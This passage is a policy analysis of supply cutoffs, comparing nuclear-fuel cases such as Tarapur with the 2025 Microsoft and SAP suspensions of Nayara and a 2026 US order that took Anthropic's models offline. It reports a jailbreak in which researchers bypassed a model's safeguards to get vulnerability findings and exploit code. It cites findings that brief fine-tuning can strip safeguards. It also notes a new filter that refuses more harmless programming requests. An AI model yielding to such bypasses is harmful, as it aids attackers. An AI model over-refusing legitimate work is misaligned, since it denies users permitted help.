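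The American exports programme will not select any package that includes an open model from a country of concern, such as China, so an Indian agency that bought an American package and also wanted DeepSeek would have to install it separately. It is still unclear whether Washington would object to this after the August letter.

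## Cloud and model access: the Nayara and Anthropic cutoffs

Two cutoffs of hosted services affected India within a year. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner, because of European Union sanctions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

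### Microsoft suspends Nayara

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49 per cent of Nayara, and the EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025.

Microsoft stopped serving Nayara four days later, according to sources quoted by Business Recorder. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, and Nayara said it could not reach its own data despite having fully paid for its licences. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email. The refinery also cut its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara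 Energy* (2025) attributes that to a lack of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

On 28 July Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft resume service. The judge called on Microsoft to respond by 30 July (Delhi High Court, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). By that day Microsoft had restored the accounts, about eight days after closing them. Nayara withdrew its petition but kept the right to return to court (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). A week later the court allowed Nayara to send Microsoft any remaining grievances and required Microsoft to address them. No judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service.

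Microsoft reversed the suspension while the sanctions were still in force. It said only that it was committed to all its customers and was talking to the EU about continuing Nayara's service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Nayara had blamed the suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and the quick reversal gives that complaint some weight. Companies have to work out for themselves what a sanctions list requires, and a company that fears heavy penalties for doing too little has a reason to suspend service before asking whether it must.

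### What SAP's contract promised

SAP, the German business-software company, suspended service to Nayara on 24 July and did not reverse the decision. Nayara sued SAP's Indian subsidiary in September. The judge, Bansal (2025), set out both sides' arguments in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* and refused to order SAP to resume service while the case was pending.

Nayara had SAP's software installed on its own machines. The suspension took away patches, expert help and the licence keys needed for new hardware, so the damage would build up gradually. Nayara said it needed the support to adapt to new Indian sales-tax rules, which had taken effect the day before the hearing.

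Nayara's lawyers argued that European sanctions did not apply because two Indian companies had made the contract under Indian law for services in India. SAP's lawyers answered that the subsidiary belonged to a German group, whose staff provided the support and could face criminal penalties in Germany. They also cited a rule that European companies must do their best to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. That rule binds only the parent, so it does not go quite as far as they claimed. But if the parent withdraws its staff, the subsidiary can provide little.

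The contract also freed SAP from liability if the export laws of various countries, including the United States, the EU and Germany, prevented it from delivering support or forced it to suspend access. The contract defined export law to include trade sanctions. Nayara had therefore paid for a service that any of several governments could stop, with no compensation from SAP. The case was still pending in March 2026, when Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* reported that the next hearing was a week away.

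### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

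Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that the company get a licence before any export of the models "until further notice". The demand covered foreign nationals everywhere. It included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

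Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. They take effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by an American law firm, identifies the two powers Lutnick cited:

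- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Lutnick cited that second risk as his reason. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, but the company described the order as taking effect immediately.

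Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. That evening it complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers lost the best model but not the whole service.

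### The security argument and the reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after the company refused. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that his agency had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

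There is a reasonable case for stopping access quickly. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to sell openly, and only safeguards separated it from Fable 5. If those safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have gained some of Mythos 5's abilities. A ban limited to China and Russia would also have been easy to evade, since an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country.

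Anthropic replied that this bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Blocking foreign access to Fable 5 therefore did not keep anything in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

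Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its tests do not show that the next bypass would be equally harmless. But the company also says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found its safeguards, old and new, extraordinarily strong. The two sides still disagree on whether Anthropic refused a fair request. Sacks says it did, while Anthropic said on the day of the order that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

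Some critics suspected the June order was revenge. Earlier in 2026 the administration had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request, which suggests a wider worry about such models. The government made that request before OpenAI's launch, while its order to Anthropic came three days after Anthropic's launch.

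Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a hospital in Canada posed no threat. Export law let the government cut off foreigners, and American users lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

### Whether the law allowed it

Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying code or technology. Anthropic's customers send questions to the company's servers and receive answers, but they never receive the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

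The government could argue that the models' answers are controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible for that reason. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without specifying which controlled items their answers would help to make.

In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked for the factual basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler later confirmed that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and said the law required none. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

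### Who got which model back

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to access Mythos 5, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, saying in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that they no longer needed a licence.

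| Date in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: release | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June: order | None | None |
| 26 June: second letter | None | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July: after withdrawal | General public, worldwide | Approved American organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but results in more refusals of harmless programming requests.

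Lutnick's withdrawal formally lifted the restrictions on both models, but *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported on 6 July that Washington had kept those on Mythos 5. The table's last row explains the conflict. Anthropic was still "coordinating with the government" over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so an Indian ministry that no longer needed a licence still could not get the model, and India had no published rule to challenge.

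The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar experience. Anthropic invited it to join Project Glasswing but then told it that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

### Reactions in Europe and India

The European Commission said on 14 June that security measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the next day that Europe was "not a security risk" (China Daily, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*). The liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the US decision and called for faster investment in European computing capacity (Renew Europe, 2026, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier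 AI models*).

These were only statements, and it is hard to find a European purchase or law that the cutoff caused. DigiconAsia notes that the Commission published its package of measures on chips, cloud services and open-source software on 3 June, nine days before the order. The cutoff later gave the package's supporters a better argument.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body on digital policy, argued in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that data centres on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop an American company from switching off its services there. It cited the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. It also cited Adobe's withdrawal from Venezuela in 2019, although Adobe soon obtained an American licence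 to continue.

India accounted for 5.8 per cent of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, second only to the United States, according to The Wire, so it had more at stake than most countries. It had joined Pax Silica four months before the order, but this did not exempt it because Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

The clearest change came at India's IT ministry. S. Krishnan, its top civil servant, said the ministry could not wait for Mythos 5 and was testing critical government code with other models, which he judged 60 to 70 per cent as capable. The ministry was still asking for access to Mythos 5, so the other models were a fallback, not a break with American suppliers. According to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*, the ministry was also speeding up work on Indian models, but the government had already chosen 12 companies to build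 them when the order came.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported calls for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek the treatment given to American allies, or at least transparent rules for trusted partners. Businesses were considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen, Chinese models they could download and run on Indian machines. Those that switch may not return quickly, because changing models requires new testing and, in some industries, new regulatory approval.

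### What a promise of continuity can do

Microsoft made the best-known promise of continuity before either cutoff. On 30 April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told European customers that Microsoft would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The company said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to let European partners use them if a court forced it to suspend service.

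Microsoft's promise to sue would not have helped Nayara, even if it had covered Indian companies. Microsoft suspended the refiner based on its own reading of a sanctions list, so there was no order to contest. The sanctions also came from the EU, while the promise was meant to protect EU customers from the US government.

A lawsuit would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June either. Anthropic had at most a few hours and faced criminal penalties, and it complied while saying publicly that the government was wrong. A supplier that promises to litigate will normally comply first too, and its customers must then wait for a judge to rule. The wait is riskier under American export law, which exempts these decisions from the statute courts usually use to review government agencies. Challengers can make only narrower claims, such as Legion LegalTech's argument that the department had exceeded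 its powers. The threat of a lawsuit may still make officials more careful, especially when they rely on a legal theory as new as Lutnick's.

The backup code is a stronger promise because partners could keep running the service without Microsoft's help, but they would not get its updates. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a copy of the weights held outside the United States. But Rozenshtein considers weights the item that export law most clearly covers, so a developer could need the government's permission to deposit them abroad. Few developers would want to deposit their best model's weights abroad anyway.

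After the June cutoff, Anthropic made its new commitments to Washington, offering earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing capacity for their research. It also asked for a "durable, transparent process" set out in regulation, which would give foreign customers some warning of the grounds for a cutoff. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He described the administration's voluntary scheme, under which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and said companies now knew his agency had tools to use against those that stayed out.

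European experts disagreed over whether to build their own models or secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Contracts are hard to rely on because suppliers write in an exemption for such cutoffs, as SAP's contract does. A customer with enough bargaining power could still ask for refunds during a suspension, regular copies of its data held elsewhere, and help moving to another provider. None of these would have kept Nayara's email running, but a separate copy would have let it reach the data it had stored with Microsoft.

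## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for compute guarantees

Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of a government letter, while India had two years' notice of the condition that ended its supply of American fuel. The fuel and compute cases can still be compared on the same points.

| | Tarapur | Eurodif | South Africa | Canada's customers, 1977 |
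|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | United States | French state bodies and Eurodif | United States | Canadian sellers |
| Form | 1963 agreement, 1966 sales contract | Shares and a supply contract | Agreement to enrich fuel | Uranium sales |
| What changed | 1978 law, after India's bomb test | 1979 revolution | 1978 law | Stricter terms, after India's bomb test |
| Who broke terms first | United States on fuel; critics say India, over heavy water | Iran | United States added a condition | Canada added conditions |
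| Stock on hand | 15–20 months at full power in June 1980; 30–35 if rationed | None, and no working reactor | None for Koeberg | Enough to keep reactors running |
| Time to replacement | French uranium arrived 35 months later | None needed until Bushehr | Bought first load in Europe | Canada resumed in about a year |
| Buyer's leverage | Plutonium in spent fuel | Little; France held its money | Little | Stocks and other sellers |
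| Later behaviour | Bought elsewhere; obtained terms allowing a lifetime reserve | Enriched at home; bought Russian fuel | Built a costly plant, closed in 1995 | Accepted Canada's terms |

| | Chip caps, 2025 | Microsoft and Nayara | Anthropic's models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | US Commerce Department | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Form | Regulation with limits to 2027 | Paid licences | Commercial service |
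| What changed | New administration | EU sanctions | Security finding |
| Who broke terms first | United States, to most buyers' benefit | Microsoft suspended a paid service | US government; foreign customers were not at fault |
| Stock on hand | Chips already installed | No email backup | None |
| Time to replacement | Years for a home-designed chip | Days for email | Weaker models at once |
| Buyer's leverage | Strong for the UAE, weak for India | A court case in Delhi | Little |
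| Later behaviour | Kept buying American chips | Used an Indian email firm, then got Microsoft back | India tested other models but still sought Mythos 5 |

Eurodif differs from the other cases because the buyer left first. India and South Africa could have kept their American fuel by accepting full-scope safeguards, but they refused. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such choice, because the order barred them by nationality and set no condition they could meet.

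### A simple model of reliance

This model is only an illustration devised for this comparison. Let R be the number of months a buyer needs to replace its supply and S the number of months its stock will last. The gap G is R minus S, or zero if the stock lasts longer. Relying on the supplier is worthwhile when the yearly saving, A, is greater than p × L × G, where p is the yearly chance of a cutoff and L is the loss per month without supply. The break-even chance of a cutoff is A / (L × G), above which the buyer should look for a safer option.

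| Case | R | S | G | L | A | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur, June 1980, full power | 45 | 17 | 28 | $8.8m | $30m | 12% |
| Tarapur, rationing fuel | 45 | 32 | 13 | $6.1m | $30m | 38% |
| Tarapur, rationing, with one more load | 45 | 47 | 0 | $6.1m | $30m | None: reliance always pays |
| Installed chips, ordinary work | 48 | 60 | 0 | $10m | $150m | None: reliance always pays |
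| Installed chips, work needing the newest | 48 | 12 | 36 | $10m | $150m | 42% |
| Hosted model, no backup ready | 1 | 0 | 1 | $1m | $0.2m | 20% |
| Hosted model, tested backup | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | $1m | $0.2m | Two cutoffs a year |

All values of A and L are assumptions, as are R for the hosted models and S for the chips. The Tarapur values of R and S are based on the historical record. French uranium arrived 35 months after June 1980, and the commission staff's dates imply that shipping the uranium, making the fuel and loading it would take about ten more months. According to a 1980 submission in the NRC files, one more load would have kept one reactor running until March 1984 and the other until August 1984. One load did arrive, which helps explain why neither reactor stopped.

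Tarapur's L assumes that electricity sold for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Enriching the station's yearly load took about 57,000 SWU, and the $30 million is a guess at how much more this would have cost at a small Indian plant than abroad. On the same assumptions, running the station at 70 per cent of power for fear of a cutoff cost India about $32 million a year in lost electricity before any cutoff had happened, about as much as the extra cost of enriching at home.

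A bigger stock would have been much cheaper than either. Three extra loads would have covered the 28-month gap at full power. If each cost $20 million and India paid 10 per cent interest, holding them would have cost $6 million a year. But the 1963 agreement limited India to about one load unless both governments agreed to more.

For chips, R is four years, the midpoint of the three to five years that India's minister gave for a home-designed GPU. The 38,000 processors in India's public scheme would rent for $21 million a month at full use, and L is about half that. The answer depends mostly on whether the buyer needs working chips or the newest ones. For hosted models, where S is zero, a buyer's only option is to shorten R by choosing and testing a substitute in advance.

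L also depends on how good the substitute is. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If this premium is small, losing access to the best model is a nuisance. If it grows, governments that depend on American models have more to lose, and Washington has more reason to restrict access.

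The model's main weakness is that it treats p, the chance of a cutoff, as fixed. A supplier chooses when to stop, and a cutoff gives it more leverage over a buyer with a large gap, G. A buyer that builds up its stock may therefore reduce p as well as G.

### New rules override old promises

Congress ended the Tarapur supply with a law passed fifteen years into a thirty-year agreement. If that is typical, a promise of compute will last only until the supplier's government changes its rules.

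The events of 2025 and 2026 support this prediction, although no legislature was involved. The Commerce Department dropped its three-year plan for chip exports after four months. In November 2026 it imposed licence conditions on some data centres that already had their chips. It applied existing powers in a new way to stop Anthropic's models, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to Winter-Levy. India had a grace period, a presidential override and votes in Congress, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes.

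The next restriction may be just as hard to foresee. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order, issued ten days before the Anthropic directive, under which companies may voluntarily show the government certain models before any "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so a foreign buyer cannot check whether a model it relies on is close to being covered.

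A promise can also fail over an unrelated issue. Merchant (2026) notes in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that Washington made its technology deal with Britain contingent on progress in separate trade talks, which allowed it to suspend the deal as a punishment.

Even a formal decision to supply does not guarantee delivery. In October 1980, days after the Senate let Carter's Tarapur order stand, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie reported that he had asked when the second shipment was "really needed" (Muskie 1980, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*), and India never received that shipment.

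### Buyers look abroad before they build at home

India replaced American fuel with French, Chinese and Russian fuel, and South Africa bought Koeberg's first fuel load in Europe before its own plant could supply any. Iran does not fit this pattern well, because it began work on enrichment before France refused to deliver.

In 2026, Indian buyers behaved much as this record predicts and looked to other existing models, some of them Chinese, as a fallback. But the IT ministry also sped up work on Indian models.

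American allies have fewer alternative suppliers of AI than India had of nuclear fuel. India could turn to France in 1982, but only the United States and China make frontier models, and Merchant considers China closed to Australia for the security and business uses that matter most. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* therefore called for a model that Australia would own and run, and for foreign data-centre companies to reserve part of their local capacity for Australian users.

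Merchant thinks a domestic model would be a waste of money because it would be too weak to replace a restricted frontier model and more expensive than importing when trade is open. One estimate puts the cost of developing frontier models at about $500 billion, while the most detailed Australian plan would spend at most A$5 billion. The argument is convincing for the most demanding work, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. It is less convincing for a tax office or a hospital, where a model a year behind the frontier may be good enough.

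Some displaced demand will bypass both allies and home industry. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored local models. He cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Brazil similarly turned to another supplier, West Germany, in 1975.

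### Distrust outlasts the cutoff

India negotiated for a lifetime fuel reserve more than twenty years after France had restored its supply, and Iranian officials were still citing Eurodif in 2025. If compute access follows this pattern, the return of Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after 19 days, would not have ended the matter.

So far it has not. Days later, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European governments were tired of waiting for Washington to decide who could use the models with the strongest cyber abilities. They had reason to worry, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In October, Winter-Levy still described much of the world as dependent on the "whims of the U.S. government".

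The prediction is about decades and has been tested for only five months. Most of this evidence is also commentary, and purchases would be better evidence. India's IT ministry kept asking for Mythos 5 throughout, just as Rao wanted to keep the 1963 agreement in 1982 because parts of it still suited India. Buyers who distrust a supplier seem to bargain harder more often than they leave.

### Leverage helps if the government feels it

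India's stock of plutonium in spent fuel was one of the main reasons Carter gave for overriding the commission. But the stock won India only one more load of fuel, and it led opponents to talk of blackmail before the House voted three to one against the shipments.

The prediction holds for chips. The UAE offered huge investments and sites for American cloud companies, and it got the best legal terms of any buyer in the Gulf or India. The prediction fails for models, because the June 2026 order covered the citizens of every ally. Leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), but they reached no agreement. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington cut off access, Newsday (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew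 the controls two weeks later, but there is no public evidence that foreign pressure was the deciding factor.

The research group Forethought suggests that countries can protect themselves by using American AI heavily, because companies would then lose more by cutting them off. India's experience counts against this. India was the second-largest user of Claude.ai, but the Commerce Department gave the order, and Anthropic's lost sales did not stop the department.

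Merchant looks for leverage over the American government instead. To provide it, an asset must be critical to the AI supply chain, hard to replace and scarce. Among the minerals Australia processes, only neodymium and praseodymium, which are used in magnets, currently qualify. Gallium could qualify if Australia built a second refinery. Ordinary data centres do not qualify because American cloud companies have spread their Asia-Pacific investments widely, committing about $36 billion to India, $18 billion to Japan and $16.5 billion to Australia.

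The two sources disagree about whether allies should make threats. Merchant argues that an ally's value lies in being reliable, so threatening to withhold minerals would destroy that value. Forethought wants allies to have a credible option of siding with China, and even suggests "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke a deal. Tarapur partly supports both views, since India's threat gained it time but also lost it goodwill. A kill switch would be a much graver threat than India's, and no American government seems likely to accept one.

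### Shares without possession protect little

Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif but could get neither uranium nor, after 2007, its dividends. The best-supported prediction for compute is that owning a share of a data center will not guarantee access to it, because whoever physically controls the site can withhold its output.

Australia is buying a similar kind of access. Amazon's cloud company will operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret computing platform. In a separate A$7 billion project, an Australian company owns the building, but OpenAI's models will run through Microsoft's cloud. Merchant warns that American control gives Washington "jurisdictional hooks" to restrict machines already on Australian soil. Australia also has jurisdiction over those machines, but its orders might not prevail.

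Nayara was better protected where it held the product itself. It lost its Microsoft email at once, but the SAP software installed on its own machines kept running without support. Forethought proposes that governments invest in AI companies in return for access. That would put the governments in Iran's old position in Eurodif, unless they also got something they could keep. Even then, Merchant calls a model copy held by the buyer a "depreciating asset", because the developer need not provide the next version.

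### Compute in return for inspection

Several proposals would offer states AI chips in return for limits or inspections, as nuclear suppliers once offered fuel. Most compare compute to uranium. Sastry and colleagues point out that both are expensive to produce, come in measurable grades and can serve peaceful or dangerous ends. They suggest that governments could track chips as they track uranium, with serial numbers, records and inspections. They also caution that chips give off no radiation for border detectors to find, that a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, and that the nuclear rules took decades and several crises to develop.

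Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, turns the comparison into a plan. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check that states met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The agreement would grow in four stages:

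1. Chip makers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry records its owners.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, which auditors check at random.
3. Makers build security features into the chips, possibly including location checks and remote enforcement.
4. Members withhold the newest chips from states outside the agency.

Belfield accepts that the plan could encourage smuggling, anger China and create the same resentment as the Non-Proliferation Treaty by dividing states into those that may hold a capability and those that may not. He replies that American controls already shut some countries out, and his agreement would at least give them a way back in.

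He also notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. That makes withholding them an effective penalty, but it also leaves compliant buyers vulnerable to a cutoff. The plan would allow members to sell to a compliant state but not require them to, so it resembles the NNPA's export conditions more than the 1963 promise to Tarapur. The agency's independence would be an improvement if members also agreed not to do what Congress did in 1978 and add conditions of their own.

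Remote enforcement would remove chip owners' main protection. If a supplier could switch off installed chips, S would fall to zero. In the model above, G would then be 48 months and the loss would be the full $21 million a month, so the break-even chance would drop to about 15 per cent a year. Before accepting such chips, a buyer should ask for much firmer supply terms or a share in the decision to disable them. Belfield lists control by several parties as a possible feature.

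*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes another scheme in which an international body would certify states and members would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. It adds that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly offered shared access to Western governments that cooperate on standards, possibly through the G7, according to Fortune (2026). These proposals all leave open what happens if a member follows the rules and the supplier still cuts off access.

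A compute reserve could protect countries against losing their supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposed international access initiative and likens it to the IAEA's fuel bank. Uranium can be stored for decades, but idle chips lose their value, so a compute bank would have to be a working data centre that rents out its capacity and frees some of it when an eligible country is cut off. The US would also have to promise not to apply its export rules to the chips inside.

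### Pooled compute and negotiated access

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. The United States controls about 75 per cent of AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, so countries other than the United States and China are unlikely to manage alone. Abecassis and colleagues believe that the mid-sized economies' existing and planned capacity, if pooled, would probably be enough for a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

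Merchant's figures raise doubts about the cost. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are falling further behind despite heavy investment. Pooling would help with money and talent, but members would still be buying American chips.

They would also have to settle whose law governs the facility, a question Eurodif faced too. A treaty like Urenco's would protect partners better than shares in a company under the host's law. Members could protect themselves further by each keeping a full copy of the finished model, whereas Eurodif's partners could not copy an enrichment plant.

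Merchant's own plan is to bargain with the United States on three levels. Australia would seek:

- a government agreement, independent of trade disputes, that exempts it from export controls on frontier models;
- commitments from AI companies to give Australian customers the same models at the same time as American ones;
- guarantees of capacity, continuity and price from cloud companies that want land and power for data centres.

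Merchant cites as a precedent Washington's certification that Australia's export controls are comparable to its own, which allows some defence trade without licences. Many countries could not get that treatment, and India, which belongs to BRICS and buys Russian arms and fuel, would find it difficult. Chatham House recommends a version open to more countries, in which a government invests in one or two specialised industries and trades their output for long-term access to models or compute.

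### What each safeguard costs the supplier

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Form for compute | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held by the buyer | Tarapur's one-load limit | Spare chips; a stored copy of a model | The power to stop its use |
| Several suppliers | Tarapur's single seller | Models from different countries; chips are harder | Much of the pressure a cutoff creates |
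| Release by fixed rule | Conditions added in 1978 and 2026 | Licence terms frozen at signing, with an outside judge | Freedom to react to new dangers |
| Compensation | Iran's frozen loan; SAP's exemption clause | Money held in a third country, paid per day of interruption | Money, but no control |

Holding stock protects the buyer best, but it is also the protection that worries AI developers most, because the stock would be a copy of the model. Gomes cites UK AI Security Institute findings that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. A developer might still place a copy in an ally's classified network, as Merchant describes, but would be unlikely to offer one to every customer.

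Fixed rules are harder to write for AI than for fuel. Researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 within days of its release, and any sensible government would want the right to act on such a report. A rule could allow an emergency suspension of, say, thirty days and require an outside body to approve any extension. But the Fable 5 cutoff would have fitted within that limit, so the rule would protect buyers only against longer cutoffs.

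Compensation is the easiest concession for a supplier that wants to keep control. It would also have spared Iran its long dispute over who owed what, if the money had been held outside France. Fully compensating a country like India for lost computing time on its public scheme would cost about $21 million a month, a trivial sum for the American government. But a country could not use that money to replace the best tool for patching its power grid's software while that tool was unavailable.

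### Why the fuel record may predict little

Two main cases and a handful of smaller ones are not much to generalise from. Knowing the events of 2025 and 2026 also makes it easy to find predictions in the nuclear record that fit them. Stating the predictions before the next cutoff would be a fairer test.

The buyers were unusual too. India had exploded a bomb, South Africa was building them, and Iran had stopped paying. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, an American brief from the 1980s, argued that India was already in breach because it claimed the right to use Tarapur's plutonium as it liked after 1993. India extended safeguards when the agreement ran out, so the feared misuse never happened, but the brief shows how little sympathy India had in Washington. Ordinary buyers of reactor fuel almost never lost their supply. On that evidence, Japan or Germany should expect reliable access to compute.

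The June 2026 order is a strong counterexample, because it cut off buyers in good standing along with everyone else. Predictions based on the fuel record are therefore too optimistic for hosted models. But the cutoff lasted less than three weeks, and the supplier lobbied to end it.

Chips also go out of date far sooner than stored uranium, and a customer can change models in days or weeks. The arguments about stock and possession still apply despite these differences, because they depend on what the buyer physically holds. The predictions about distrust and where buyers turn next are based on the choices of a few governments and are much less certain.

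The licence deadline of 17 February 2027 for data centres with large Chinese customers will be an early test of how much control a supplier keeps over chips it has already sold.
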